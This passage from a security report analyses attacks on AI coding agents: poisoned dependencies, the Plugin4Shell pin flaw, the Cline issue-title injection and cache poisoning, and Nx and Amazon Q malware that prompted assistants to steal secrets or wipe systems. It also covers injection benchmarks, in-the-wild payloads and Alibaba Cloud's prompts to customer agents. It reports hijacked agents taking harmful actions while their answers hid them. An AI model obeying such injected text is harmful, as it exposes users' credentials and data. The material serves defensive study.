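With a rebuild every 48 hours, a malicious release available for 12 hours would have about a one in four chance of being installed, assuming the server uses the package and uvx picks the newest version. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

In one week, the MCP servers on Corelight's workstation connected more than 1,600 times to 11 company management systems, including the firewall. Code hidden in a dependency would have had the same access.

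Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation downloads dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. Lagermann says every administrator he has asked was using at least one such server. He chose whom to ask, so this does not establish how common the problem is among companies. But the problem probably extends well beyond Corelight's lab, because it is caused by a standard way of starting servers.

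Corelight froze the dependencies of five servers by installing them once from lock files, launching them directly and turning off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their packages never changed. But when the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, including some that mattered for security. A company that freezes a server therefore has to check it for known vulnerabilities and update it deliberately. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked every night, which a small company may not be able to do.

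### Plugin4Shell: pins that the agents did not verify

A Git commit should be a stronger pin than a version number, because Git computes the commit's identifier from the code and its history. If the code changes, so does the identifier. Plugin marketplaces for coding agents therefore review a plugin at one commit and record that commit's identifier. The agent is then supposed to install exactly that commit.

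AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI asked Git for a plugin's recorded commit but did not check which commit they received. Git also accepts other kinds of names for a version of the code, so someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the recorded identifier lead to different code. The agent would then report that it had installed the approved version.

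Trent writes that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace a harmless installed plugin with a malicious one without the user doing anything. AIR calls the attack zero-click, which is fair, although the user must have installed the plugin first.

The attacker also needs control of the plugin's repository. This is realistic, because AIR had earlier reported 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that someone could hijack by taking over the repositories behind them. AIR says the flaw left "millions of agents vulnerable", but this counts products with the missing check, not agents that used a plugin an attacker controlled. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, which it says was unaffected. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That claim is hard to defend, because postmark-mcp came a year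 earlier and OX's marketplace test five months earlier.

A marketplace can block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from code hosts that reject misleading names, which in practice means GitHub. AIR notes that this would exclude other hosts the agents support and would not protect Gemini CLI. A simpler fix is for the agents' makers to have the agents check that the commit they received matches the one they requested.

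According to Trent, AIR told the companies in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its report, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Trent recommends turning off automatic plugin updates in any agent that still lacks the check. Users would then have to install security fixes by hand and should check the downloaded code each time, because the recorded commit alone would not show whether it was the version the marketplace had reviewed.

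## From a GitHub issue to a tampered release: the Cline case

An attacker usually needs the publisher's credentials to release a malicious version of an existing package under its real name. In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. The theft probably began when an AI agent in Cline's build system read the title of a GitHub issue.

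Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in December 2025 and disclosed it in *Clinejection* on 9 February 2026. Cline's account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), agrees with *Clinejection* on how such an attack would work.

### How an issue title could lead to the release credentials

GitHub runs automated jobs, such as testing code or publishing a release, for the projects it hosts. On 21 December 2025 Cline added a job that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue, to sort it and write a first reply. The job pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Unlike in the GitHub and Sentry attacks, no developer had to ask the agent to read anything.

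Cline let this job read the project's code and write to issues, but not change the code. The only credential the job could reach directly was the key for using Claude. However, jobs on a project's main branch share a cache of files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Cline's nightly release job took its dependencies from that cache and held the credentials for publishing to npm and to two marketplaces for editor extensions.

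The release job looked up the dependencies under a name computed from the project's lock file:

name = operating system + "npm" + H(lock file)

The hash H changes when the list of required packages changes, so the job does not load an outdated copy by accident. It doesn't protect against tampering, because it is computed from the list and not from the stored files. Cline's lock file was public, so an attacker could work out the cache entry's name in advance. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds its size limit. Code running in the issue-sorting job could therefore fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine copy, then store a tampered copy under the same name. The next nightly release would load that copy and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

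The attack depended on two failures, and fixing either would have blocked it. First, text from strangers reached an agent that could run commands, which Rizwan calls "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Second, a job with few permissions could change files that the release job relied on. If Claude could only read files and reply to issues, an injected title might have produced an inappropriate comment. The attacker's code would have stayed in a short-lived job without publishing credentials if the release job had downloaded its dependencies afresh.

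Cline also required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the nightly credentials could publish those too. The two marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher, not to one extension. On npm, Cline used the same package for nightly and production versions, so anyone with the npm token could publish a production release without approval.

### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

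Khan tested only the start of the attack. He made a copy of Cline's repository, used his own Claude account and put an instruction in an issue title. Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. He worked out the rest of the attack from Cline's public job files and his experience with the same cache technique on other projects.

| Step | What Khan showed | Evidence about the attacker |
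|---|---|---|
| An issue title gets Claude to run code | It worked in a copy of the repository | Khan calls this the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the attacker used it |
| That code replaces files in the shared cache | He did not test this on Cline | Between 31 January and 3 February, nightly release jobs failed in a way characteristic of a tool Khan had published |
| The release job exposes its credentials | He did not test this | On 10 February somebody emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working npm and Open VSX credentials |
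| The attacker publishes a release | He did not test this | Cline confirmed an unauthorised release on 17 February |

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an attacker "reportedly" exploited the injection. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done but reports no issue or log showing that it happened. Khan's explanation is still the most likely, because the release job showed signs of tampering and held the kind of token that the attacker later used. The attacker would not have needed Khan's report, since the security company Aikido had already publicly described this type of misconfiguration.

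### Eight hours on npm

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried to reach the company three more times over the following weeks. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked their work on a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. Khan forwarded the anonymous email the next day, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked everything.

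At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The security company StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a user account had published the release by hand, without the signed build record that earlier releases had. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorised one at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

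StepSecurity estimates that the release was downloaded about 4,000 times, though fewer machines may have been affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is independent evidence that the release reached real machines. The release did not affect Cline's editor extensions, which had been the focus of most of the concern.

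The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added command that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Rizwan writes that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". But Likhith calls it a particularly dangerous choice, because it is designed to run permanently in the background with access to the terminal and the whole disk, and because earlier versions had a flaw that let an attacker take control of it.

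Rizwan is right that the release contained no malware, but he understates the risk of installing a program with that much access that users hadn't asked for. Likhith overstates the danger, because the command fetched the newest OpenClaw, which already had the fix for that flaw, and neither account describes anyone using OpenClaw to enter a victim's computer. The same token would have let the attacker publish real malware, and nobody has explained why they didn't.

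### Other agents in build systems

Cline's mistake was to connect a general-purpose agent to a sensitive place, but agents sold for this work have had similar problems. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University attacked three of them: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

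In the attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents, injected text in a pull request or issue got the agent to post its own credentials in a GitHub comment. The attacker did not need a shared cache, because the agent's own job had access to the credentials. The attacker also did not need a server to receive them, because the comment exposed them. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10.

Copilot Agent was better protected. A person had to assign it the malicious issue, and GitHub had added a filter for sensitive settings, a scanner for leaked secrets and a network firewall. Guan got past all three and obtained four credentials. The firewall could not stop the theft because it had to let the agent send code to GitHub, and the stolen data left the same way. GitHub at first called this a "previously identified architectural limitation". Its later plans include credentials limited to particular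 jobs, which would reduce what a manipulated agent can reach.

### Nx: malware that gave orders to AI assistants

In August 2025 an attacker used a supply chain compromise of Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week, to send prompts to other people's agents.

This attack also began with a title, but no model read it. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that an Nx job checked pull request titles and inserted them into a script. The attacker wrote commands in a title, and GitHub's machine ran them with permission to change the repository. The attacker then used the release job to steal Nx's npm token. As with SQL injection, a developer can fix this kind of flaw completely by passing the title to the script as data.

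Khan had noticed this flaw too. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, he warned about it publicly on 21 August, about six hours after Nx introduced it. Nx tried to undo the change the next day, but the vulnerable job remained accessible. The attacker published the malicious packages on 26 August. Strumpflohner says they were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says just over five.

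Once installed, the packages ran ordinary code that collected access tokens and settings and uploaded them to public repositories on the victims' GitHub accounts. They also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If they found one, they started it with its approval prompts switched off and instructed it to list files of likely interest, which the malware would then upload.

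The ordinary code stole most of the valid secrets. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and that researchers verified over 2,000 distinct secrets. The AI assistants helped the attacker get data in under a quarter of cases, and the roughly 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default folder restrictions blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files.

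GitGuardian (2025), another security company, found that of 366 systems where the malware targeted an assistant, only 95 (26%) produced the requested list. The companies disagree about how many victims had an assistant installed (Wiz says half, GitGuardian a third), but both found that the AI step usually failed.

The attacker might have had more success with more practice. They used three versions of the request during the attack. One claimed that the assistant was doing an authorised security test, and Wiz links that wording to refusals, although the operators of GTG-1002 got Claude to do a good deal of work with a similar story. GitGuardian describes the refusals as an unintended but valuable security control. They helped here, but a request to list configuration files can also be legitimate, so a model has little evidence of an attack if the request is worded plainly.

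Two days after the packages appeared, attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Many victims were slow to cancel their tokens, as Cline later was. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the uploads.

One company lost much more. According to Google's account in The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026), attackers used an employee's stolen GitHub token to gain full control of the company's Amazon cloud account in less than 72 hours. They copied files and destroyed production systems. According to the article, an AI tool on the employee's computer helped find the secrets. But Wiz's analysis shows that the malware took GitHub tokens directly, so this attack would probably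 have succeeded without AI.

### Amazon Q: a prompt that never reached the model

A month before the Nx attack, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a tampered version of its coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub token with too much access. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the change to 13 July. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release to 17 July and its discovery to 23 July.

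According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, the added code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent whenever the extension loaded, then give it a prompt. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt was an instruction to delete local files, cloud storage, servers and user accounts under the pretext of cleaning the system.

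A syntax error stopped the code, so the agent never received the prompt. AWS found no changes to customers' systems, and McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reports the company's statement that no customer lost data. Johnivan mentions speculation that a working prompt could have put a million developers at risk. That figure is at best an upper limit, because the prompt could have deleted something only if the developer also had the command-line agent set up and the model followed the prompt.

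OWASP uses this incident as an example of tool misuse, although the agent made no tool call. The attacker's prompt reached AWS's official release, which is good evidence of a weak release process but doesn't show whether Amazon Q would have followed the prompt.

### What an attacker gains in each direction

An injection can lead to a supply chain compromise, as it probably did at Cline, and compromised software can deliver a prompt, as the Nx packages did. The attacker gains much more in the first case. An issue title could let an outsider run code inside Cline's build system. The Nx malware was already running on the victim's computer with the victim's permissions, so it could have searched for the files itself, just as it collected the tokens itself. The Amazon Q code could likewise have deleted files without using an agent.

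Using an agent may still benefit attackers. Wiz suggests that a prompt makes malware more flexible and may help it avoid detection, because security software has had less exposure to attacks of this kind. But more things can also go wrong. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, Wiz's comparison of several such campaigns, describes prompts carried inside malware as a recent development, so attackers may still get better at using them.

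The Nx malware started AI assistants in a mode that skips approval prompts, so the prompts could not protect the victims. On some machines, the attempt failed because Claude's software required the user to accept that mode first. Other makers could add the same step, and employers could disable the mode on computers that hold valuable credentials. Even with both measures, malware could still search the disk without using an assistant.

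### What trusted publishing would have changed

Cline and Nx both responded by moving to npm's trusted publishing. Under this system, a project does not keep a permanent npm token that someone could steal. GitHub vouches for the identity of a particular release job, and npm gives that job a credential that expires within minutes. If a project keeps an old token as well, npm accepts a release under either condition:

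accept the release ⇔ valid token ∨ (repository and job match the registered ones)

Likhith says that all earlier legitimate releases of Cline had used trusted publishing, whereas Rizwan lists it among the changes made after the attack. Either way, the old token still worked on 17 February, and trusted publishing can't stop an attacker who has a working token. Signed build records didn't block malicious releases either. The malicious Nx versions lacked them, which helped Nx spot the attack, but npm still let people install those versions.

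Without a permanent token, the thief could not have waited until 17 February to publish. But trusted publishing alone would not have prevented an attack through the cache. npm would have accepted Cline's nightly release job as a trusted publisher, so code running inside that job could have obtained a credential and published a release immediately. Nx now also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor, which would have stopped such an attack.

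An attack in September 2026 exploited that trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes an attacker who took over a maintainer's account, rewrote the release job for an MCP server package and published a malicious version. That version had a valid build record because the project's own release job had built it, and it remained the latest version for about 35 minutes.

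npm's check of the repository was also weaker than it looked. The company Bloom Security found that npm recognised a trusted repository only by its name, so anyone who registered a name that a maintainer had given up could publish the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. Under the new rules, the first successful release ties the package to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say whether this also covers packages that had published before the change.

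Users can partly protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. StepSecurity sells a check that rejects npm versions less than two days old, and the consultancy Thoughtworks recommends a short review period with an exception for urgent security fixes. A two-day wait would have protected users from the unauthorised Cline release, the malicious Nx packages and the tampered Claude Code extension, all of which were gone within half a day. It would not have helped with Amazon Q, whose tampered version went unnoticed for six days.

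## How often injections succeed in tests and in the wild

Researchers who demonstrate an attack seldom say how often it fails. Benchmarks and competitions include the failures, so they are better evidence of how often a model follows an injection. But their results depend heavily on the set-up. In Anthropic's tests of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, the injection success rate ranged from 0% to 78.6%.

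### What a test measures

A tester gives the agent an ordinary task and places the attacker's text in something the agent will read while doing it. The tester also sets the attacker's goal in advance, so that software can check whether the agent carried it out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

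Such a test needs two scores:

attack success rate = runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ all attacked runs

utility under attack = runs in which the agent completes the user's task ÷ all attacked runs

The task-completion score matters because an agent can resist every attack by refusing to work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B with injections that imitate the markers chat software puts between messages. Without protection, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 46.2% of runs and finished the user's task in 31.9%. A filter called PromptGuard, which discards any tool result it flags as suspicious, cut the attack success rate to 0.2%. But the agent then finished only 16.2% of the users' tasks, because the filter had discarded data the agent needed.

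A high second score does not prove that an agent is safe either, because the assistant in the email scenario could summarize the other messages well and still hide the deadline.

### How a small rate grows over repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. The formula for EchoLeak's chance of being retrieved applies here too. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

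1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The security company Gray Swan found that a single strong attack against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%.

The formula overshoots because the attempts were not independent. Suppose injections never succeed in 37% of the test cases and have a 7.5% chance per attempt in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the rate reaches 34% after ten attempts and levels off at 63%. That is close to Gray Swan's result, although three numbers are not enough to prove that this is the true pattern.

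A company therefore cannot work out its own risk from an average. An attacker might try a hundred times against one resistant set-up and fail every time, but an attacker who tried once against each of a hundred companies that resembled the test cases would probably succeed four or five times.

### The public competition

Gray Swan also ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They attacked agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

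Anthropic proposed the competition and its model did best, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants. The UK and US governments' AI institutes advised on the scoring.

An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and the agent's final answer didn't reveal it. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the language model's check in about half of those. The published 8.5% success rate therefore leaves out many attacks that caused the harmful action but that an attentive user might have noticed.

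Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The overall success rate would be 12.8% if it were calculated as a share of submissions instead of all attempts.

The rates Dziemian and colleagues report are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a real attack will work. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker often lacks. The organisers also had the developers' extra filters switched off. But participants had to hide their attacks, which lowered the rates, and many attempts came from inexperienced people. For those last two reasons, it is too strong to call the rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, as the paper does.

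Successful attacks on every model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were still finding weaknesses when the competition ended. They successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Capability explained little of the difference between models. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance.

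Coding agents had the lowest rate, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios, built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training. The lower rate is only mildly reassuring for developers, because a successful attack on an agent that can run commands may do far more damage than one that hides an email.

### Attacks that work on several models

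An attacker may not know which model a company uses, so Dziemian and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between models. They reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5.

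The researchers conclude that attacks that beat a well-trained model exploit something more general about how models follow instructions. The evidence suggests this but is limited, because only 44 of the attacks came from Opus 4.5. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to use on another, which may have made attacks seem to transfer better than they do.

One family of nearly identical attack texts, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 attacks in this family came from one participant, so a single person with a good template can threaten many products.

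Such figures also go out of date quickly. In the reruns, Gemini 3 Pro followed 16% of the transferred attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why developers' figures do not compare

Developers publish test results for newer models in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes the card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. VentureBeat had earlier covered the card for Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Opus 5 from July. In the table, "safeguards" are protections that Anthropic adds to the model.

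| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, without safeguards | 0% across 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% for one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, without safeguards | 31.5% per attempt |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt |
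| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.5% for one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |

The rates of 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8 come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 was worse. In the browser test, the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

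Even one company's tests of one model can produce different results. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in Gray Swan's competition, 2.5% among the attacks the researchers reran, and 4.7% in Gray Swan's set of strong attacks. The first figure includes every failed idea that participants tried, while the other two come from preselected attacks.

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score, where higher is better. Subtracting that score from 100 would not make it comparable with Anthropic's attack success rates. VentureBeat explains that OpenAI tested only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and used attacks it already knew about.

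It is fairer to compare several companies' models on the same test. In the results that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 2.0% against Opus 5. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but Gray Swan gives developers the competition attacks that beat their own models, and a model trained on such attacks may do better on similar tests than against unfamiliar attacks.

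Headlines can also make too much of a zero. In The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the claim rests on a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about

3 ÷ n

Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of zero in 129 browser environments with its safeguards on and its reasoning mode off. With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.3%. That calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers have good reason to use different ones.

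### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many benchmarks, including MCPTox and the framework comparison by Shaikh and Montaruli, use a fixed list of injections. This makes a test easy to repeat, but developers can learn to block the texts on the list, and an attacker whose injection fails can write another.

Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and others, as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences reported to have a 0% attack success rate. Dziemian's team used a search method from that paper in its own tests. One language model writes eight candidate injections, and the agent runs with each of them. A second model scores how close each run came to the attacker's goal, and the first model uses the results to write the next eight. The search ends when an injection works or after 31 rounds.

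He and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.6-27B that other researchers had trained to resist injections with a method called SecOPD. Five fixed attacks succeeded against it 0.5% of the time on average, while the adaptive search succeeded on 30% of tasks.

Some of that gap comes from the choice of tasks. The adaptive search used only 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks on them already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. But the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have succeeded more often.

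Damianakis and Psounis found that the fixed lists of attacks in common benchmarks also leave out whole kinds of attack. In a competition where people could adapt their attacks, participants favoured the techniques that benchmarks include least.

### When more training attacks gave less protection

Developers also run automated attackers against their models, keep the injections that work and train the models to ignore them. He et al. compared two such attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% and collected 4,282.

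The researchers then trained agents on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model copies recorded correct actions. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The table gives each agent's worst result against three unfamiliar attacks, two of them adaptive, on the same 40 tasks. The last column is for a third attacker, which the researchers designed.

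| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

In three of the four set-ups, PISmith's larger collection left the agent easier to hijack than RL-Hammer's did. Both agents were trained, so this doesn't show that training made agents worse than no training would have. The result is also less firm than "three of four" suggests. With 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so two of the four differences amount to a single task, and only the first row shows a large gap.

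He and colleagues think the attackers kept rewording a few techniques. Once an attacker finds that it can, for example, claim the user's task is already finished, it earns the same reward for using that claim again on every other task. Their own attacker therefore earns an extra reward for novelty:

novelty reward = s × (1 − e)

Here s is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it does not. The value e, between 0 and 1, measures how fully the techniques already found explain the injection. A working injection that only rewords an old technique gets almost no extra credit.

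PIPETTE's collection gave the best protection in every row and was the largest of the three on both models, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied. Lack of variety is a plausible explanation, but it is unproven because a language model estimates e and the researchers have not checked its judgements against people's. They do not claim it is the only cause.

Imitation training led to low attack success rates, but training on either of the older collections also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B finished from 40.2% to about 16%. With PIPETTE's full method, Llama-8B finished 41.2%. That method adds a reasoning step in which the agent checks that each action serves the user's request, and it supplements the reward for the whole run with feedback on individual tokens. Adaptive attacks, tested on three models, still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

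The number of successful attacks in a developer's internal testing is a poor guide to safety. A buyer would learn more from the number of distinct attack techniques, but developers may not publish it. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that the testing process for Google's Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, but that Google has not published how many it covers.

### Injections found on the open web

In the wild, researchers can count published injections more easily than the agents that obey them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month and found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the starting number, that percentage does not show how common they are. Damianakis and Psounis cite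 a separate scan that found over 12,000 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000.

Many of the injections are harmless, such as jokes or requests to change the agent's tone. Forcepoint described ten it found on live sites, some plainly criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that one contained full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and another tried to make coding agents delete files. A milder one told the AI to credit a particular consultant and recommend his services.

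Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects that organised tools were involved. Forcepoint searched for stock phrases addressed to language models, so it would probably have missed an injection worded like EchoLeak's, which read as a request to an employee. Scans of public pages also do not cover email, shared documents or private error logs.

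These searches found attempted injections, but scanning a page cannot show whether an agent read it, obeyed it or had a payment tool to misuse. OX Security's component study has the same limitation because it counted malicious text in packages, not victims.

### What criminals are building

On 13 August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect injection. This is evidence of intent, but the tools may not have harmed anyone.

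The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026), mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. That figure combines three subjects, and discussion of AI as a whole rose by 45%, so it is weak evidence about injection in particular.

MONST3R-AI, a product Bitsight found on sale, is an agent that criminals run themselves to look for weaknesses in other people's systems, without injecting anything. It uses stolen keys, so the keys' owners pay for the model. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

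Confirmed harm from injected text is much harder to find. Cline's unauthorised release is one of the strongest candidates, but nobody has published the issue title that supposedly started it. Still, a lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none, because these attacks can be hard to notice. A hijacked agent makes authorised tool calls, and in the competition, among models with published breakdowns, about a quarter to a half of harmful actions came with an answer that showed no sign of them.

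### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to customers' agents

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted sending instructions to its customers' agents. A developer in China had been using an agent with the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when many of his requests began to fail. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that some of the error responses contained a long English text addressed to the agent.

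The text was worded as part of a security check. It contained requests for the agent to provide the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, operating instructions and available tools. None of this was needed for what the developer had asked the agent to do. This was an indirect prompt injection, even though it came from the customer's own cloud provider.

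The developer repeated the request with a separate program to check whether someone had tampered with his tool or his connection, and confirmed that the response came from Alibaba Cloud's own address. He got the same text from a different client, but only when the request carried the official tool's exact identifier. He ran these checks on his own machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but the company's statement then established where the text came from.

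Alibaba Cloud said frequent calls by the agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer could get the text with a single request. However, his account may already have been flagged after his earlier hour of heavy use.

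A provider has a legitimate interest in detecting abuse, but it could have blocked the requests or asked the customer for the information. By asking the agent instead, it risked obtaining a customer's private details without the customer seeing the question. The secure connection could not prevent this because it verified only who had sent the text, not whether the agent should obey it.

The developer sent nothing back, and there is no public evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data. Customers can check their agents' logs for requests to the address in the prompt.

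## Defences that limit a deceived agent

Training makes models less likely to follow injected text, but an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once. The UK's NCSC therefore advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do. In the agency's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C tells them to imagine giving an attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. If the worst result would still be unacceptable after they have reduced the risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

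He prefers safeguards in ordinary software, which applies a rule the same way however persuasive the text is. He recommends, for example, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing, a rule that came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A coding agent that opened a Sentry error report would then have only the privileges of an anonymous website visitor, which would prevent it from running an attacker's command but also from fixing a genuine error.

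### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

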